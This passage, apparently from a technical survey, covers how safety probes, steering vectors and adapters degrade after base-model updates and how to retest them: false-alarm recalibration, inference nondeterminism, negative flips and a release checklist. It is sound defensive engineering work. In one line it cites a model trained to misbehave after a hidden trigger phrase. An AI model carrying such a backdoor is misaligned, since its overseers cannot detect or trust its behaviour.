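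Tsatsos's results fit this pattern. His probes kept their AUC, but the share of harmful-sounding but harmless prompts they flagged at their default threshold was 29% to 42% on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason in *Feature Drift*, where they argue that fine-tuning mostly keeps the features a model has already learned but changes when and how strongly they are active. Harmful prompts would then still score higher than harmless ones, but the scores would have shifted.

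### Recalibrating, realigning and refitting

Recalibration takes the least work. The developer runs about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recalibration doesn't necessarily restore detection. On the Mistral model with 15% false alarms, the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which thresholds set on harmless prompts from a different source stayed off target.

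If the ranking has suffered, the developer can try realignment before collecting labels. This means running the same prompts through the old and new models and finding a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations back into approximately the old ones. The old probe then computes $w \cdot (A h_{\text{new}}) + b$. Duan used this method on 111 stale probes and counted all of them as repaired. A probe only had to recover half of its lost AUC to count, but the probes typically recovered much more. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, about the same as before the update.

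Realignment restores a probe's ranking of inputs more reliably than its threshold. Shire and Kim tested realignment in 27 cases. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 with one way of fitting $A$, and in 13 with another. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore check its threshold and recalibrate if necessary.

Refitting needs labelled examples, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, estimated how many. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. For a probe that reads every layer of a Qwen2.5 model and judges whether statements are true, the error, defined as 1 minus the AUC, was roughly

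$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the model's size in billions of weights, $D$ is the number of labels, and $E(N)$ is the lowest error the probe can reach with unlimited labels. A probe with no labels has an error of 0.5, which is chance. Getting 90% of the way from 0.5 to $E(N)$ takes about 11,600 labels for a model with 7 billion weights and 3,600 for one with 72 billion, so larger models need fewer labels. In the most favourable family, the constant was 400 instead of 3,400. These tasks were deliberately difficult, and simpler probes needed fewer labels to approach their own limits.

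Whether a new model requires new labels depends on what the labels describe. Whether a request asks for a bomb recipe doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can run the old labelled requests through the new model and fit the probe to the new activations. Wu and Wei write that a new model requires new labels, but they used the same six collections of text for all 20 models. A probe that predicts whether the model's own answer will be harmful does need new labels, because the new model will write different answers.

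### Probes that measure distances to examples

Developers can also redesign a probe to depend less on one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. If $g(x)$ is the list of all the model's activations for prompt $x$, joined across layers, the probe reads

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}$$

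for each anchor $a_i$, usually 300 of them. Suppose a prompt has the activations (1, 0) and an anchor has (0.6, 0.8), so that the angle between them is 53°. If a new model rotates everything by 90°, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first activation of the prompt has gone from 1 to 0, which would ruin an ordinary probe that read it, but the angle is still 53°.

After the refusal fine-tuning described earlier, anchored probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost 0.03 to 0.04 in AUC, while ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10. On the 7B model, anchored probes lost at most 0.012 and ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08. Rotation is probably not the main reason, though, because Bakker and Louizos got these results using the anchors' activations from the old model, and recomputing those activations with the updated model brought no consistent benefit.

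The method even allows some transfer between unrelated models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have layers of the same width, so an ordinary probe trained on one will run on the other, but it performs no better than chance there. Anchored probes for unsafe answers reached average AUCs of 0.86 and 0.84 on models they had not been trained on, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 on the models they were trained on. The drop was larger at a strict false-alarm rate. Transfer can also fail completely. A probe that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 when transferred to the open model GPT-OSS 20B, although the information was present in that model, since a newly trained probe reached 0.79.

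### How much each attachment depends on the base model

| Component | What it needs from the base model | What can go wrong after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Readable text | It misses new phrasing or new kinds of harmful answer |
| Probe | The same scale and direction of activations in the layers it reads | Wrong verdicts |
| Side network | The same activations, often in every layer | Wrong verdicts, or poor text if it also helps to write |
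| Steering vector | The same response to the vector in all later layers | A weaker or stronger effect and different side effects |
| LoRA adapter | The weights it was trained with, often in dozens of layers | Corrections that no longer fit |
| Removable module | The core it was trained with | It has to be trained again |

None of these studies tested all the components on the same update, so this order rests mainly on how the components work. Text filters depend least on the model, and Duan notes that they are easier to reuse than probes. Mistral enlarged the vocabulary of its 7B chat model from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens between versions 0.2 and 0.3. This change would not affect a text filter, but an adapter that mixes its own logits with the model's would no longer have a score for every token.

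Side networks are more complex than linear probes, but this is unlikely to protect them from changes to the base model. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the false-alarm rate still doubled in seven of nine cases, compared with eight for the linear probe. *HyperSafe*, by Aliev and colleagues, partly addresses the problem because it can generate a new side network for the updated model.

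Steering vectors and adapters depend more on the base model because they alter its computation. If the new version is already more cautious, an adapter that corrected the old one may cause needless refusals. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of problem as a correction cascade.

Some steering vectors carry over between related models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took a refusal vector from a chat model and used it both to cause and to prevent refusals in the corresponding base model. For LLaMA 1 7B, however, they found evidence that chat training had created additional or different refusal mechanisms. A vector may therefore still work after an update that strengthens an existing mechanism but fail after one that replaces it.

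### What to check after an update

Any fine-tuning of the base model or change in the prompt format is a reason to retest its probes, and quantization calls for at least a quick check. The first thing to measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. With a 1% target, the expected number of alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts is about 10, but chance alone will often produce anywhere from 4 to 16, so detecting small changes requires a larger set. Checking only for a drop in AUC is a poor substitute for measuring this rate. In tests across many layers, an AUC rule of this kind detected 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while an estimate from the mean and spread of harmless scores detected 92%.

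The developer also needs stored harmful prompts, because harmless ones alone could not have shown that the probe on the updated Mistral chat model was missing most harmful requests. It is best to record results separately for each kind of harm, because Duan's probes failed unevenly across them. Duan also found that a model trained on facts available before the update, such as a probe's layer and original AUC, could predict fairly well which probes to test first, which helps when there are too many to test at once.

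Steering vectors and adapters need a test of the whole system on both harmful and harmless requests. That test needs to include a search for questions that the old system answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The base model's own refusals need testing even if the probe still works. Shire and Kim describe another concurrent study in which a probe's AUC was preserved when the model was compressed, but this did not guarantee that the compressed model would still refuse harmful requests.

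## Testing whether a change left everything else alone

A team that changes a safety component has to check that the rest of the system still behaves as before. The right test depends on which grade of preservation the team has promised.

### Comparing outputs token by token

To test exact preservation, the developer runs the old and new systems on the same prompts with the same random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws. On every prompt where neither version of the component acts, the two replies should match token by token. Comparing the logits is a stricter test, because slightly different logits often produce the same token.

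Even an unchanged model can fail this test. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software chooses the order of additions partly by the batch's size. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York"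 and eight as "New York City". When the software used the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

These differences can also affect benchmark scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of a small reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was up to 9% with 16-bit numbers and almost zero with 32-bit numbers. A developer who tested the old component on one kind of machine and the new one on another could easily mistake this variation for a side effect of the change.

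Some serving software has a deterministic mode, but it doesn't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if the same model, machine setup, prompt and random state always give the same logits, down to the last bit. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. The fourth matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between logits computed while writing a reply and logits computed while rereading it. That failure matters because developers often compare two systems by running both over a stored reply. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed at least one comparison in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

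Their guarantee applies to a fixed machine setup. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to also fix the order of additions across different types of GPU. Speed is still an obstacle in live services. In one *LLM-42* (2026) experiment, a single request that needed deterministic output slowed a batch of 11 by 56%. The slowdown matters less for a release test, which the developer can run separately from the live service.

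If determinism is not available, the developer can allow for small numerical differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that many systems pick a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each logit $z_i$ and taking the highest total. With the same seed, a reference system can recompute the totals and score the token $c$ that the tested system chose:

$$\delta = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c).$$

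Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how much randomness affects the choice. If the reference system's top token has a total of 7.31 and the chosen token has 7.30, rounding is a likely explanation, but if the chosen token has 4.20, something else has changed. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct setups. The method reliably detected a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, but smaller changes took thousands of tokens, and a few were hard to detect at all when the comparison mixed different GPUs.

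### Comparing distributions

A component without a gate changes the logits on almost every prompt, so the developer can only test whether the change is small. The developer usually starts by having the old system answer held-out prompts, which were not used to build the component. The developer then runs both systems on the same prompts and answers, computes the KL divergence between their predictions at each token, and averages the results. Using the same text matters because two replies that differ in one word soon can't be compared token by token.

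A small average divergence can hide a serious change. Suppose a 300-token answer includes the sentence "Foxglove leaves are poisonous". In one new system, the probability of "poisonous" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the probability of "edible" rises by the same amount, and nothing else changes. In another, the probability of the most likely token falls from 0.9 to 0.855 at every position, and that of a single alternative rises from 0.1 to 0.145. The average divergence is about 0.009 in both cases, but only the first system is likely to call a poisonous plant edible. Averaging over prompts causes the same problem. If a component changes 1% of prompts, with a divergence of 0.5 per token, and doesn't affect the others, the average is only 0.005. Developers therefore need to look at the largest values for individual tokens and prompts, and at separate averages for each subject.

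Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The number of changes for a given KL divergence varied about fourfold between models and collections of text. A better guide was the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

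$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

Total variation, averaged over tokens, was close to the share of tokens whose top choice changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%. For pairs from different models and texts, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of cases, while total variation ranked the pair wrongly in 1.3%. For pairs from the same model and text, KL ranked them wrongly in only 0.2%. A team that tests every release on the same prompts can therefore keep using KL, but it shouldn't use a limit from another study, such as the 0.1 that Siu and colleagues used for steering vectors. Felicio did not test adapters or fine-tuning and warns that they need to be checked separately.

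The calculation can also go wrong. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that the standard KL divergence functions in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, are unreliable for nearly identical distributions. They can return zero for distributions that differ, or a negative number, which is mathematically impossible. In one group of tests with 16-bit numbers, most values were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was around 0.001, which a safety team might well want to measure. The usual advice is to replace negative results with zero, but this hides the error without correcting it. Higher precision helps but can't recover what rounding has already removed from the stored probabilities, so the researchers recommend a numerically stable formula that starts from the two models' logits.

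### When accuracy stays at 80%

An unchanged benchmark average can hide changes in individual answers, as in the earlier example of two systems that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 750 | 50 |
| Old system wrong | 50 | 150 |

The 50 questions that went from right to wrong are negative flips. Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Dividing the flips by all the questions gives 50/1,000, or 5%. Dividing them by the questions that the old system got right gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The two rates differ more on harder tests. If the old system had answered only 200 questions correctly, 50 negative flips would give rates of 5% and 25%.

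The negative flip rate comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version mislabels pictures that the old one got right. The rate is the number of these new errors, called negative flips, divided by the number of all items. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, each had an accuracy of 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%, although nobody had tried to change anything.

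Language models behave similarly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found compressed models whose accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original while up to 13.6% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Roughly as many answers turned right as turned wrong, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options, because models tend to choose their wrong answers by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance changes those answers more often.

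Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the relation as

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f - 1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the number that flipped either way, and $f$ is the share of flips that were improvements. In the example, $V$ is 100 and $f$ is 0.5, so the score doesn't move. If $f$ were 0.4, the score would fall by 2 points. The researchers compared 69 compressed versions of two models. KL divergence was a good indicator of heavy damage, but among the versions closest to the original it had no clear relation to the overall score, because it mainly reflected $V$ and said little about $f$. A team therefore needs to count flips even if the KL divergence is low.

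### Reducing and predicting negative flips

In *MUSCLE*, an early attempt from Apple to reduce negative flips in language models, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company replaces the base model and retrains its task adapters. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday understanding, only from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong. The researchers then trained a "compatibility adapter" to imitate the new model wherever the adapter predicted the next token correctly, and the old model elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update it slightly increased negative flips.

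Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which answers an update will turn from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that predicts these negative flips in six updates and six benchmarks, measuring the flips as a share of the questions the old model got right. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer helped more often, but no signal was best everywhere.

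Confidence also worked much less well when the researchers included questions that the old model had answered incorrectly. On one multiple-choice test, its AUC fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. In live use, developers usually don't know which of the old model's answers were right. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but only one of three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. These signals can help a developer decide what to inspect first, but they can't replace a full comparison.

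### How many prompts a rare effect needs

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts and finds no unwanted change. If the true rate of such changes is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of finding none in $n$ prompts is $(1 - p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

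| Prompts without a change | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 changed replies a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. It also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If 1% of the prompts concern chemistry, a sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of them, and finding no changed replies among those 30 rules out only rates above 9.5% for chemistry prompts. To get the 0.1% limit for chemistry, the developer needs 3,000 chemistry prompts. The prompts also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, because they search for prompts that fail.

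### Control runs and many comparisons

Any count of changed answers needs a control. The simplest is to compare the old system with itself under normal conditions. If this produces 12 negative flips in 1,000 questions, a new component that produces 15 has probably done little harm, but one that produces 50 has almost certainly done harm. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold similarly, using correct runs on different machines. For a retrained component, a second control is to train the old version again with a different random seed. The differences between the two copies show how much retraining changes the answers without any new policy.

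Comparing a component with a random change of the same size can show whether an effect comes from that particular component or from any disturbance. Felicio found that compression methods moved the gap between the top two tokens about as much as random noise did at the same KL divergence. But when Ong and colleagues tested steering vectors, a random direction had almost no effect.

Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. If a developer tests 67 independent behaviours at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, about three will still look significant, and the chance of at least one is 97%. The Holm correction, which Felicio used, reduces false alarms by setting stricter thresholds for each result's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The $m$ p-values are sorted from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below $0.05/m$,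 the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above the second threshold of 0.025.

The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, so it is a poor choice when a missed effect could be dangerous. A safety team can treat the results that are significant without the correction as provisional and test them again on new prompts.

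### Effects that nobody thought to test

Even long lists of measures, such as the 67 behaviours in the cross-effect matrix and the 15 metrics in SteerScope, cover only what someone thought to include. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had prevented the system from choosing the most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recount that the bug went undetected for weeks, although it put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Few teams would have written a test for that symptom.

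Developers can compare tokens or distributions without a list of symptoms to look for. They can sort the prompts by how much the reply changed and read the most affected ones. This can reveal unexpected changes, but only if some prompt in the collection triggers them. For example, the model that Betley, Tan and colleagues trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase would have passed any comparison that left out the phrase. Adding recent user requests, other languages and long conversations makes the collection less likely to miss a change.

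### A release check for a changed component

A developer can combine these tests in the following order, with the quickest ones first.

1. **Write down the intended change.** List the kinds of request that should get different treatment, the grade of preservation promised for everything else, and the largest side effect the team will accept. Setting the limits before seeing any results prevents the team from adjusting them to fit.
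2. **Check that nothing else changed.** Confirm that the base model's weight files are identical to the old ones, and that the prompt format, serving software and machines are the same.
3. **Measure the noise.** Compare the old system with itself on the test prompts.
4. **Compare the gates.** Run the old and new filters or gates over stored requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, and read the cases where their verdicts differ. For a probe, check the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.
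5. **Test exact preservation where the design promises it.** On requests where neither version acts, compare the outputs token by token with deterministic software. Investigate every mismatch.
6. **Compare distributions where the component acts on harmless requests.** Compute the KL divergence and total variation from the logits, and inspect the worst tokens and prompts as well as the averages.
7. **Count negative flips.** Report them separately for each subject, state which denominator the rate uses, and compare them with the control. Use enough prompts in each important subject to support the promised limit.
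8. **Test safety on the whole system.** Use harmful requests, jailbreaks that were not in the training data and complete agent tasks. Passing all the earlier steps doesn't prove that the new component does its job.
9. **Release it gradually.** Start with a small share of users and keep the old component ready to restore. Whenever users report an unexpected change, add it to the tests for the next release.
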